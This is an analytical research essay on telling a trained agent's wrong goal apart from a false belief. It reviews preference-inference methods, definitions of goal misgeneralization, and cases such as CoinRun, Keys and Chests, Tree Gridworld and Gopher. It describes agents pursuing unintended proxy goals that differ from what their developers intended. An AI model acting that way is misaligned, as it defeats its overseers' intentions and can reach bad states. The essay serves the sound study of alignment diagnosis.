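In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulate a person who walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. An observer knows the map and sees the route, but doesn't know which food the person likes, which places he thinks are open, how easily he gives in to temptation or how erratically he chooses.

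Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by dividing the worth of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1 and a step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which is worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes his mind and takes the $100. A naive agent doesn't foresee such reversals, so he takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees them and takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

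Each candidate explanation combines a set of utilities, a set of credences, a type (naive, sophisticated or neither), a discount rate and a level of noise. The program calculates how likely each candidate would be to walk the observed route, assuming that the probability of a move rises exponentially with its expected utility. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(candidate | route) ∝ P(route | candidate) · P(candidate)

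The last term is the candidate's prior probability. Evans and colleagues give every unknown a uniform prior over a limited range and treat the unknowns as independent.

Suppose someone takes the longer route to the cafe, past the noodle shop, which is closed. He may be avoiding the donuts on the shorter route, or he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If he is confident that the shop is open, the route is most probable when he likes noodles a lot. If he knows it is closed, his taste for noodles doesn't affect how probable the route is. The program therefore returns a probability for each combination of belief and taste instead of picking one.

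We can treat the fork in the same way. Suppose the rewarding coin is worth 1 to the agent, the wall is worth *w*, and the agent believes with probability *p* that the coin is at the wall. The agent then goes right whenever *w* > 1 − 2*p*. If *p* and *w* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent goes right in three quarters of cases, and *p* is above one half in two thirds of those. After seeing the agent turn right, we should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to its having thought the coin was more likely to be at the wall.

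If *w* can instead range from 0 to 10, nearly every combination sends the agent right, so we learn almost nothing about its belief from the turn, and the probability drops to 0.51. The agent did the same thing in both calculations. We changed only our guess about how much an agent might value a wall, and we couldn't have used the agent's behaviour to decide which guess to start from.

Evans and colleagues tested their priors against human judgement. They showed 50 people three trips by the same agent, two ending at a donut store and one at a cafe. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, because the trip to the cafe took the route that avoids temptation. A program that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of the 50 people, 27 (54%) chose the cafe, which is too close to half to say that people in general would agree with the program.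 In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip. Both they and the program favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation as explanations.

The program and its human judges may share assumptions that fit people but not a trained network. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

### Tasks with known goals

If we already know the goal, we can infer the beliefs from behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* does this first and infers unknown goals afterwards. People perform several tasks whose rewards the researchers have set. The researchers assume that each person plans well given her beliefs, and that her beliefs about the controls are the same in every task.

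In task *i*, the value that a person puts on action *a* in state *s* is

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*ᵢ(*s*′)].

*R*ᵢ is the known reward, *V*ᵢ is the value she puts on the next state *s*′, and the average is over the next states she expects. The program searches for the expectations that make her observed actions most probable, again under the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely.

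One task is not enough to identify her beliefs, because if the only task is to reach a certain square, a belief that every button leads straight there explains any sequence of presses. The same kind of explanation made the pit-lover rational. With 49 target squares and four buttons, no button can lead straight to all the targets for which she presses it. The simplest explanation of why she presses "left" for some targets and "down" for others is then that she thinks each button moves her in a particular direction. The researchers also tried a prior that keeps her beliefs close to the real dynamics. It helped when she mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but not reliably when the mix-up varied from square to square.

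In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets grew. Given these beliefs, a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning recovered accurate rewards from behaviour for which it had produced inaccurate rewards when it assumed the agent's beliefs were true. A program that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first and then the rewards.

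Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the inferred beliefs matched a slower version of the game. To assist the players, a program used those beliefs to work out what they expected each key press to do, then chose the thruster that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

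This supports the inferred beliefs only indirectly, since nobody knows what the players believed. The assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The researchers point out that people who know the real physics may still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate, and they would then act like people with a false belief.

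Rohin Shah and three co-authors (2019) went further in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They treated the whole planner as unknown and trained a neural network to imitate it, including its biases. To start, they needed either tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the person is close to optimal. Chan and colleagues report that the method gave very little advantage over treating people as noisily rational. Shah and his co-authors blamed the neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation would, so the poor result may be due more to the network than to the idea of learning biases.

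Setting a known goal is easy with people, because we can explain the task and pay them to do it. Developers can choose a trained agent's reward function, but they can't assume the agent pursues that reward, because that is what they are trying to find out.

### Choices between partial trajectories

Many AI systems learn what people want by showing them two clips of behaviour and asking which is better. A common way to interpret the answers is to assume that people add up the reward within each clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen next. For example, a chess player judges a sequence of moves largely by the position at the end. They therefore propose that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

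score = Σₜ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(*s*_T)

The sum is the reward within the clip, and *V*(*s*_T) is the reward the person expects after the clip's final state. *r* represents her goals, and her beliefs about the future affect *V*.

Suppose Ada is judging clips of the coin game and wrongly thinks the rewarding coin is at the wall. A gem lies just before the fork, and picking it up is worth 0.5 to her. She values ending a clip on the right-hand path at 1 and ending it on the left-hand path at −1. (The numbers come from an example by Marklund and Van Roy.) In one clip, the agent ignores the gem and goes right, which scores 0 + 1 = 1. In another, it takes the gem and goes left, which scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

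Ada prefers the clip without the gem. If a program assumes that she only adds up the reward within each clip, and sees this pair often enough, it will conclude that she would rather not have gems. A program that uses the bootstrapped return can avoid the mistake by comparing other pairs. If she picks one clip over another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−difference in score)), her choices look like this:

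| First clip | Second clip | Scores | Probability that she picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gem, ends on the right | gem, ends on the left | 1 and −0.5 | 0.82 |
| gem, ends on the right | no gem, ends on the right | 1.5 and 1 | 0.62 |
| no gem, ends on the right | no gem, ends on the left | 1 and −1 | 0.88 |

In the second row, both clips end in the same place, so Ada's expectations about that place cancel out. The probability of 0.62 corresponds to a difference of 0.5, which is the gem's true worth. The third row gives the difference of 2 that she sees between the paths. The program infers the gem's worth correctly without information about whether her expectations are true.

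Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under the following assumptions:

- A reward function accounts for the person's preferences between complete, infinitely long futures.
- She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future that she imagines following from it.
- In the futures she imagines, the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

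Under these assumptions, at least one pair of *r* and *V* fits her preferences between clips, and the *r* from any such pair also gives her preferences between complete futures. This holds even if her beliefs about the future are completely wrong, because in the proof they change the recovered reward only by a constant, the average reward she expects in the long run. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which infinite future is better.

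The theorem uses preferences between all possible clips, including sequences of states that the environment doesn't allow, but fewer preferences may be enough in practice. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly thought that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. The program recovered the same reward from both people, but it needed about 15,000 choices between three-step clips to do so with reasonable accuracy when the clips in each pair ended in different states. It learned faster from pairs that ended in the same state.

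Both simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes. Real people might instead judge each move by how far it falls short of the best available move, given their own beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy show that if those beliefs are false, even a program that uses the bootstrapped return can recover the wrong reward, and so attribute a mistake about the environment to the person's goal.

The method also can't correct a mistake about what a clip already shows. Suppose one clip shows the agent touching the coin on the left. If Ada mistakes that coin for a decoy, she sees no reward in the clip, and the program infers that she doesn't value touching it. The mistaken coin-seeker may have made this same mistake. Marklund and Van Roy assume that reward depends on a state the person observes, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

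### Slightly wrong assumptions

Each of these methods assumes a link between reward and behaviour, so Skalse and Abate's warning about slight errors in that assumption applies to them too. An example with a taxi driver shows how a slight error can become a large one.

The motorway saves the driver 10 minutes, but he believes it raises his risk of a fatal accident by one in a million. He considers such an accident as bad as losing 10 million minutes, or about 19 years, so the extra risk is equivalent to an average loss of 10 minutes. He has no other feelings about motorways, so he is indifferent between the two routes. Suppose an observer thinks he believes the extra risk is three in a million. That would be equivalent to an average loss of 30 minutes, so she concludes from his indifference that he enjoys motorways enough to make up for the other 20. An error of only two in a million about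 his credence leads her to attribute to him a taste for motorways worth twice the time the motorway saves.

Suppose an action might lead to an outcome worth *K* more than the alternative, and the observer's estimate of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome is off by ε. Without discounting, the reward the observer infers for the action is then off by ε*K*. Even a tiny ε causes a serious error if *K* is large enough.

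Other errors do less harm, such as misjudging how sensitive an agent's choices are to value. If the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, doubling the agent's sensitivity and halving its rewards leaves its behavior unchanged, so an observer who misjudges the sensitivity gets only the scale of the rewards wrong.

Methods that estimate beliefs are less prone to this problem, but only if the beliefs they consider include something very close to the agent's real ones. The lunch model allows false beliefs about which restaurants are open, but not about where the streets lead. If someone took a detour because he didn't know about a shortcut, the program would have to attribute the detour to his tastes, temptation or noise.

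An example from Chan and colleagues shows why over-optimism helped the observers who knew about it. An icy grid has a hole and two rewards of different sizes. An agent that knows it may slip steps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so observers can't infer its goal from that step. An over-optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the risk.

Random mistakes can also help an observer infer what someone values. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows only which one she prefers. If she instead picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, she picks an option worth 0.1 more about 52% of the time and an option worth 2 more about 88% of the time, so the frequency also shows how much more she values it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while noisy behaviour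 identifies it completely.

The observer had to decide between four possible reward functions. She learned almost nothing from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but watching the short-sighted driver, who planned only three steps ahead, gave her about as much information as ruling out two of the four. However, she knew how the drivers planned, and nobody knows as much about how the coin game's network plans.

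### Learning from labelled examples

Another approach is to train a network on agents whose beliefs and desires we know. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulate pedestrians who visit 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat or study. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. On each trip, he picks a kind of place according to his preferences, chooses one of that kind that he believes is open, and walks there by a fairly short route.

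The network takes as input ten past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses those estimates and the current path to predict his destination (the paper's "goal"). During training, it receives the true preferences, beliefs and destinations. Doering and colleagues don't claim that it could learn to infer them from behaviour alone.

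For pedestrians it hadn't seen before, the network picked the right destination out of 24 on 36% of trips after half the path and 57% after the whole path. It was much worse at identifying false beliefs. It classified 76% of the beliefs correctly, but always answering "open" would have scored about 87%, because only about 13% of the places in the test were believed closed.

A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of reported closures that are correct with the share of actual closures that the network finds. The network scored 0.39 on the test trips and 0.52 in a version with more false beliefs, and Doering and colleagues conclude that it had mainly lacked examples. But F1 tends to rise when closures are more common. A program that always answered "closed" would have gone from 0.24 to 0.46, so the network's improvement is weak evidence that it got better at inferring beliefs.

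When the researchers removed the belief component, the accuracy of the predicted destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the preferences made the predictions much less accurate. Someone could therefore predict destinations well in this environment with a poor account of what the pedestrians believed. This doesn't mean that beliefs are unimportant for explaining behaviour, because each pedestrian believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so most trips would have been the same if all his beliefs had been true.

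Doering and colleagues also tested how the network's predictions responded to changes in its estimates of a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. Replacing his preferences with a preference for another kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to such a place by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking his destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for new pedestrians. In the simulation, nobody sets out for a place he believes is closed, so the correct probability was zero. The network had learned the direction in which a false belief changes behaviour but underestimated the size of the change.

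### What each method had to be given

| Method | What it infers | What the observer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference from routes | tastes, beliefs about which places are open, temptation and noise | prior probabilities for all of these, and a map that the agent also knows |
| Tasks with known goals | beliefs about the controls, then goals in other tasks | the goals in several tasks, and beliefs that stay the same across them |
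| Learned planner | the way the agent plans, and its rewards | known rewards in some tasks, or near-optimal behaviour |
| Choices between clips | rewards, and the value the person expects after each clip | many choices by someone who scores clips as assumed and sees correctly what they show |
| Training on labels | preferences, beliefs and destinations | the true answers for many similar agents |

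Most of this is unavailable for the network in the coin game. Its developers have no tasks in which they already know its goal, and because it outputs only moves, they can't ask it which of two clips it prefers. They can assign prior probabilities, but at the fork the result depends heavily on the priors they choose. They could try to create labelled examples by training some networks to seek the wall and others to have a false belief about the coin, but to label those networks correctly, they would already need a way to tell a wrong goal from a false belief.

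## What the definitions of goal misgeneralization assume about belief

Researchers have diagnosed wrong goals in trained agents without first finding a way to rule out false beliefs. Two definitions of goal misgeneralization give the conditions for making this diagnosis. Under both, the mistaken coin-seeker would count as a case of goal misgeneralization, even though it has the goal its developers intended.

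### Scoring a route against possible goals

We predict how a stone falls from the laws of physics, but a program that plays Go is easier to predict if we assume it wants to win. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this contrast into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to actions, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. Langosco and colleagues base their definition of goal misgeneralization on the same calculation.

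Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that an observer sees. She works out how probable it is under each kind of description:

P_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | *R*)·P(*R*)

P_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | *d*)·P(*d*)

*R* is a possible reward function, *d* is a possible device, and P(*R*) and P(*d*) are their prior probabilities. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description. Bayes' rule can then be used to infer which reward function the policy seems to pursue.

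An agent's beliefs could enter the calculation only through P(τ | *R*), the probability that an agent with goal *R* takes trajectory τ. Langosco and colleagues suggest two ways to calculate this probability. The first is the maximum-entropy formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, which scores a trajectory by the reward it actually earns. A trajectory that misses the coin is therefore evidence against the agent wanting the coin, whatever the agent expected to find.

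The second way is to train an agent on *R* and see which trajectories it produces. They consider this too resource-intensive in practice, and it could also give a surprising result. An agent trained on the original levels with a reward for the coin would presumably run to the wall at the fork, as the real agent did, so the intended reward would explain the failure very well.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of trajectory that they wrote by hand. Each candidate goal was to reach one particular square. They assumed that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and averaged over all values of ε. A best action lies on a shortest path in the real grid, so the likelihood uses the true dynamics. In the table, a lower figure means a better explanation.

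| Trajectory | −log P_agent | −log P_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| random moves, unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the second trajectory, their model of goal misgeneralization, from the incompetent third one. But the second trajectory could also come from an agent that wants the goal and hasn't noticed that it moved. Suppose we add beliefs to the formula. An agent that wants the goal and believes it is in the usual place has the same best actions, at every step, as an agent that wants the usual place for its own sake. Both therefore give τ the same probability, and

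P(wants goal, false belief | τ) / P(wants place, true belief | τ) = P(wants goal, false belief) / P(wants place, true belief).

This ratio depends only on the priors, however long the trajectory is. Leaving beliefs out of the formula amounts to giving the false belief a prior of zero.

Orseau and colleagues did not have to make this assumption, because their general theory allows the agent's model of its environment to be imperfect and to improve with experience. In their experiments, though, they calculated solutions for each of four goals on the real grid. One system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away, and the method treated the detour as random error. An observer might also have suspected that the system had the map wrong. In a comment on the online essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, someone who helped develop Langosco and colleagues' definition calls it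 flawed, partly because the agent may have an inner world model that extends beyond the states of the training environment.

The definition is also unclear about mistakes in perception. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with an agent that misreads the screen because they corrupted its view by changing the contrast. But their paper introduces goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" when it lies somewhere new, which also sounds like misreading the screen. The first agent flounders and the second reaches a particular place, so the definition classifies them differently based on how purposeful their behaviour looks, although an agent can look very purposeful while acting on a mistake.

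### Asking what a system could quickly learn to do

Shah and colleagues want a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards, such as language models. They say that a model is capable of a task in some setting if one can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training briefly on a little extra data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, we can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things are true in the new setting:

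- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition makes this definition stricter than the one from Langosco and colleagues, because it excludes an agent that heads purposefully for the wrong place but is unable to do anything better. But it doesn't exclude the mistaken coin-seeker, because a little training on levels with the coin elsewhere would probably correct its belief.

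The second condition takes no account of belief. Someone who searches the wrong drawer for his keys wants to find them, but we can view his behaviour as performing the task "search this drawer" very well, and not as performing the task "find the keys" well. By this standard, he is capable but has the wrong goal, though it would be a mistake to conclude that he doesn't care about his keys.

The same gap appears in tests that try to confirm the diagnosis. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks that its agents do badly because they pursue a proxy goal, one that correlated with the real goal in training. It measures how well the agents achieve the proxy goal and how well they do on levels where the two goals agree. High scores on both show that the agents aren't incompetent, but a competent agent with the right goal and a suitable false belief would also get them.

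### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents generally ran past it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It picked up the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right, with random jumps. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. The company behind their paper sells a remedy for the problem, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. Shah and colleagues found that their own version of the agent scored nearly the same when they made the coin invisible.

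The agent therefore largely or entirely ignores the coin. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would do this, and so would one whose goal was to get the coin but which mistook this coin for scenery and expected the real one at the end of the level.

Some evidence counts against that expectation. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind it. An agent that expected a coin at the wall could now see that there wasn't one, and a reasonable coin-seeker would try the object on the left. But the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained have no memory and choose each move from the current picture alone, so they can't detect that an earlier expectation has failed. Anyone who favors the false-belief reading must therefore also assume that a picture of a wall without a coin doesn't lead the network to expect the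 coin elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. So its goal, if it has one, is to move right rather than to reach the wall. We can adjust the false-belief explanation too, by supposing that the agent seeks the coin and believes it is always further to the right. Whenever we refine the goal to fit a new arrangement of the level, we can refine the belief to match.

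To separate the readings, we need a test that changes the evidence about the coin. Suppose developers train a new agent on levels where the coin may be at either end. A flag points to the correct end 90% of the time, and several arrows each do so 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the flag points right and *n* arrows point left, the odds that the coin is on the right are

9 × (3/7)ⁿ.

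The odds in the flag's favor are about 1.65 to 1 against two arrows and about 0.71 to 1 against three. An agent that wants the coin and weighs the evidence should therefore follow the flag against two arrows but not against three. If an agent does this with combinations of signs it never met in training, the simpler explanation is that it has a belief about the coin, rather than a separate desire for each combination. This test would show whether such networks form beliefs about the coin. It can't be run on the original agents, because nothing ever served as evidence of the coin's position for them.

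### Keys, shields and trees

In a maze game called Keys and Chests, an agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible.

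The false belief would be that more keys will be needed. This was always true in training, where keys ran out before chests did. The maze is evidence against the belief, because it shows how few chests remain. But the agent loses very little by collecting an extra key. The discount factor in training was 0.999, so a 20-step detour multiplies the value of the last chest by 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The detour is worthwhile if the agent sees a chance of just over 2% that the extra key will open another, equally valuable chest that it would otherwise miss.

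The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it already holds. A desire for keys explains this only when combined with a false belief, since the agent seems to mistake the pictures for keys it could still collect.

Developers could measure how far the agent will go out of its way for another key when one chest remains and it already holds one, three or six keys. Its interest should fade as its surplus grows if it wants keys only to open chests, but there is no obvious reason for this if it wants keys for their own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes close to such a test by recording how many keys its agents carry. No test level has more than three chests within reach, so the paper treats an average above three keys as a sign that an agent gives keys too much priority, but an agent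 that expected more chests than there were would also carry extra keys.

Shah and colleagues tested a similar case in Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster and is then used up. They trained some agents on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. The agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did this much less.

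An agent trained on short episodes may simply like shields, or it may believe that the monsters will return. In one example from the paper, an agent lost four points in three steps before it found a shield. If a shield would save four points when monsters return, it is worth more than an apple to any agent whose credence in their return is above 1/4. But the agent sees the whole grid, and nothing in its training showed destroyed monsters coming back, which counts against the second explanation. An agent can hold at most ten shields, so one useful test is whether it tries to collect an eleventh. An agent that collects shields for protection has no reason to do so, provided that it has had the chance to learn about the limit.

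The false-belief reading seems strongest in another of Shah and colleagues' examples, Tree Gridworld. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and it learns as it goes, without a separate test. The chance that a new tree appears at each step rises with the number still standing:

0.3 × log(1 + *n*)/log(11)

The chance is about 0.26 with seven trees standing and one in a million with none, a minimum the researchers set. At first the agent was too clumsy to chop down many trees. Once it improved, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

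Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as chopping sustainably and the agent's goal as chopping as fast as possible. But an agent that wants the most trees over time would also chop as fast as possible if it believed that trees always grow back at the same rate. The agent's early experience gave it little reason to doubt this, since there were nearly always plenty of trees. Such a mistake concerns the environment's dynamics, which Langosco and colleagues associate with capability. Alternatively, the agent might have been too short-sighted to care about later trees. One could distinguish this short-sightedness from the false belief by varying the regrowth rate before the trees run out and seeing whether an agent that has experienced several rates adjusts.

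### The partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent is the hardest case to explain as a false belief. When the researchers replaced its expert partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent kept following its partner and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

The obvious false belief is that the partner knows the order. This was true in training, but in the test the agent could observe its penalties, which were evidence against it. If the agent starts with odds of a million to one that the partner is an expert, and a penalty is 100 times as likely when following a bad guide as when following an expert, then three penalties bring the odds down to even and a fourth makes them 100 to 1 against. An agent that learned from its penalties would soon stop following the partner.

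A defender of the false-belief reading could argue that the agent never had a chance to learn what a penalty implies about its partner. In training, following the partner led to the right spheres, so penalties mostly came from the agent's own mistakes. The agent might take each new penalty to mean that it is following badly, and conclude that it should follow more closely. This is possible, but it requires a second false belief to explain why the agent keeps the first.

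Or perhaps nothing the agent observes can change its belief about the partner. Then it is doubtful that we should call it a belief, because it makes the agent follow its partner regardless of the evidence, just as a desire to follow would.

Two tests would help tell whether the agent has a wrong goal or a false belief. First, researchers could remove the partner and see whether the agent changes its choice of sphere after a penalty. If it does, it can use penalties as evidence, which makes its persistence with the anti-expert look more like a wrong goal. If it doesn't, it was never using penalties as evidence. Second, researchers could falsify the reward the agent observes, so that it sees penalties while following a real expert. If it keeps following its partner in every case, the observed reward plays no part in its decision.

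### Asking "What's 6?"

In the last example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about sums such as "*j* + *o* − 6". In each one, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher mostly asked the right number of questions for sums with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a pointless question before answering, such as "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

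Gopher might instead have believed that 6 stood for some other number, but the worked dialogues are evidence against this because they contain constants that the computer never asks about. A more plausible false belief is that the user expects a question in every dialogue, since all ten examples had one. The instructions are evidence against that belief, though not decisive, because they say that the computer gives the answer when it knows the values of all the variables.

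One can test whether Gopher takes 6 for an unknown by replying "7" to its question. If it then gives 9 as the answer to 6 + 2, it was treating the numeral as a letter. If it still gives 8, the question was a formality. To test the other belief, one could state in the prompt that the user doesn't want unnecessary questions. Even if the questions then stopped, that sentence might have corrected a belief about the user or given the model a new instruction to follow. These are hard to tell apart in a model that takes both its information and its task from the same text.

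### If the label only predicts behaviour

Defenders of the term can reply that it was never meant to describe what an agent really wants. A commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues that the "behavioral goal" is what misgeneralizes, meaning the goal we ascribe to a system to model what it does. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the agents-and-devices calculation rests on Dennett's intentional stance, so it doesn't require a deeper fact about what the agent wants. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

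If goals are only a means of prediction, they should predict well. The best evidence that they do comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others learned a second object afterwards. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score and converted the difference between two scores into the probability of each choice, using the same formula as for Ada's choices between clips.

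Scores that were fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

This is good evidence that such agents have orderly preferences off-distribution. But a score combines what an agent wants with what it expects. Brown and Young found that an agent trained on a second object often kept a preference for features of the first. Such an agent may still want the old object, or may still expect it to bring a reward. They also found that training on one feature could change how much an agent valued another, an effect they call feature confusion. Perception might explain this in some agents. None of this affects the predictions, because the agents had the same information about rewards throughout the tests.

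The reply is therefore consistent, but it means we can conclude less from the label. Langosco and colleagues warn that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Whether the agent would keep doing so as it learned more about the world depends on whether its failure came from a goal or a belief.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

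A stronger reply is that there is a fact about what an agent wants, and that we can find it inside the network. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state from what the agent has observed, another predicts the next state after each action, and the third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted reward along each, and favours those with the highest totals.

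If the mistaken coin-seeker were built like this, its error might be in its state estimate, which would place the rewarding coin at the wall. The wall-seeker would estimate the state accurately, but its reward model would assign a high reward to the wall. Researchers who could read these parts would know which agent they had.

The reward model is harder to classify than its name suggests, because it is trained to predict something. Suppose that it gives the wall a value of 0.9. We can say that the agent wants to reach the wall. We can also say that the agent wants reward and believes that walls bring it, since

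0.9 = credence of 0.9 that the wall brings reward × utility of 1 for reward.

The network contains only the product, so reading it out leaves us with two unknowns again.

Whether a state is a belief or a goal depends on its role in producing choices. A belief should change with the evidence and serve whatever goal the agent has at the time, while a goal should select among outcomes and stay the same when the agent learns where things are. By this test, the same reward model can count as either. If it continues to learn after deployment, a few visits to the wall without a reward will lower the 0.9, just as they would weaken a belief. If developers freeze the model, nothing that happens to the agent will change the 0.9, and the model will direct the agent's planning as a desire would.

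Shah and colleagues give an even simpler example without noting this ambiguity. An assistant learns to book flights by fitting three weights, for cost, stops and night flights, to Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which also fit those choices, and then books her an expensive night flight. Even though we can see everything inside this assistant, we can describe the weights either as its goal or as its false belief about what Alice likes. They would be working as a belief about her if the assistant changed them when she told it that she prefers cheap flights, but as described, it has no way to take such advice.

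Many trained networks may not have separate parts for goals and beliefs. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question to what extent single-network policies plan towards internal goals, although they cite evidence that such networks can learn to predict the results of their actions. A network that has always had the same goal may never have needed to store that goal separately from information about where things are.

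*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) provides an extreme case, in which the agent follows a small, readable decision tree. In training, the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree shows that the agent had not learned to look for the target, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the target or the lava. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, although getting stuck looks more like a capability failure under both definitions. Such a tree is a rule from observations to moves, and we can know the whole rule without finding anything in it that is specifically a belief or a goal.

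### The actor, the critic and decoded maps

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside their CoinRun agent, which has an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves are strengthened. They compared these estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

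In a typical run through a level with a permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. If the actor had been trying to reach the state with the highest estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and continued to the right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic had learned different proxy goals.

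But the critic's estimate is a prediction, so a high value at a wall without a coin is also a false expectation of reward, which is close to what the false-belief reading requires. However, only the actor chooses moves at test time, and its moves didn't follow the critic's high estimate for the wall. The network's mistaken expectation therefore apparently doesn't guide its behaviour, and there is no clear sign of what the actor expects. Being able to read either component isn't enough for researchers to identify the agent's goal.

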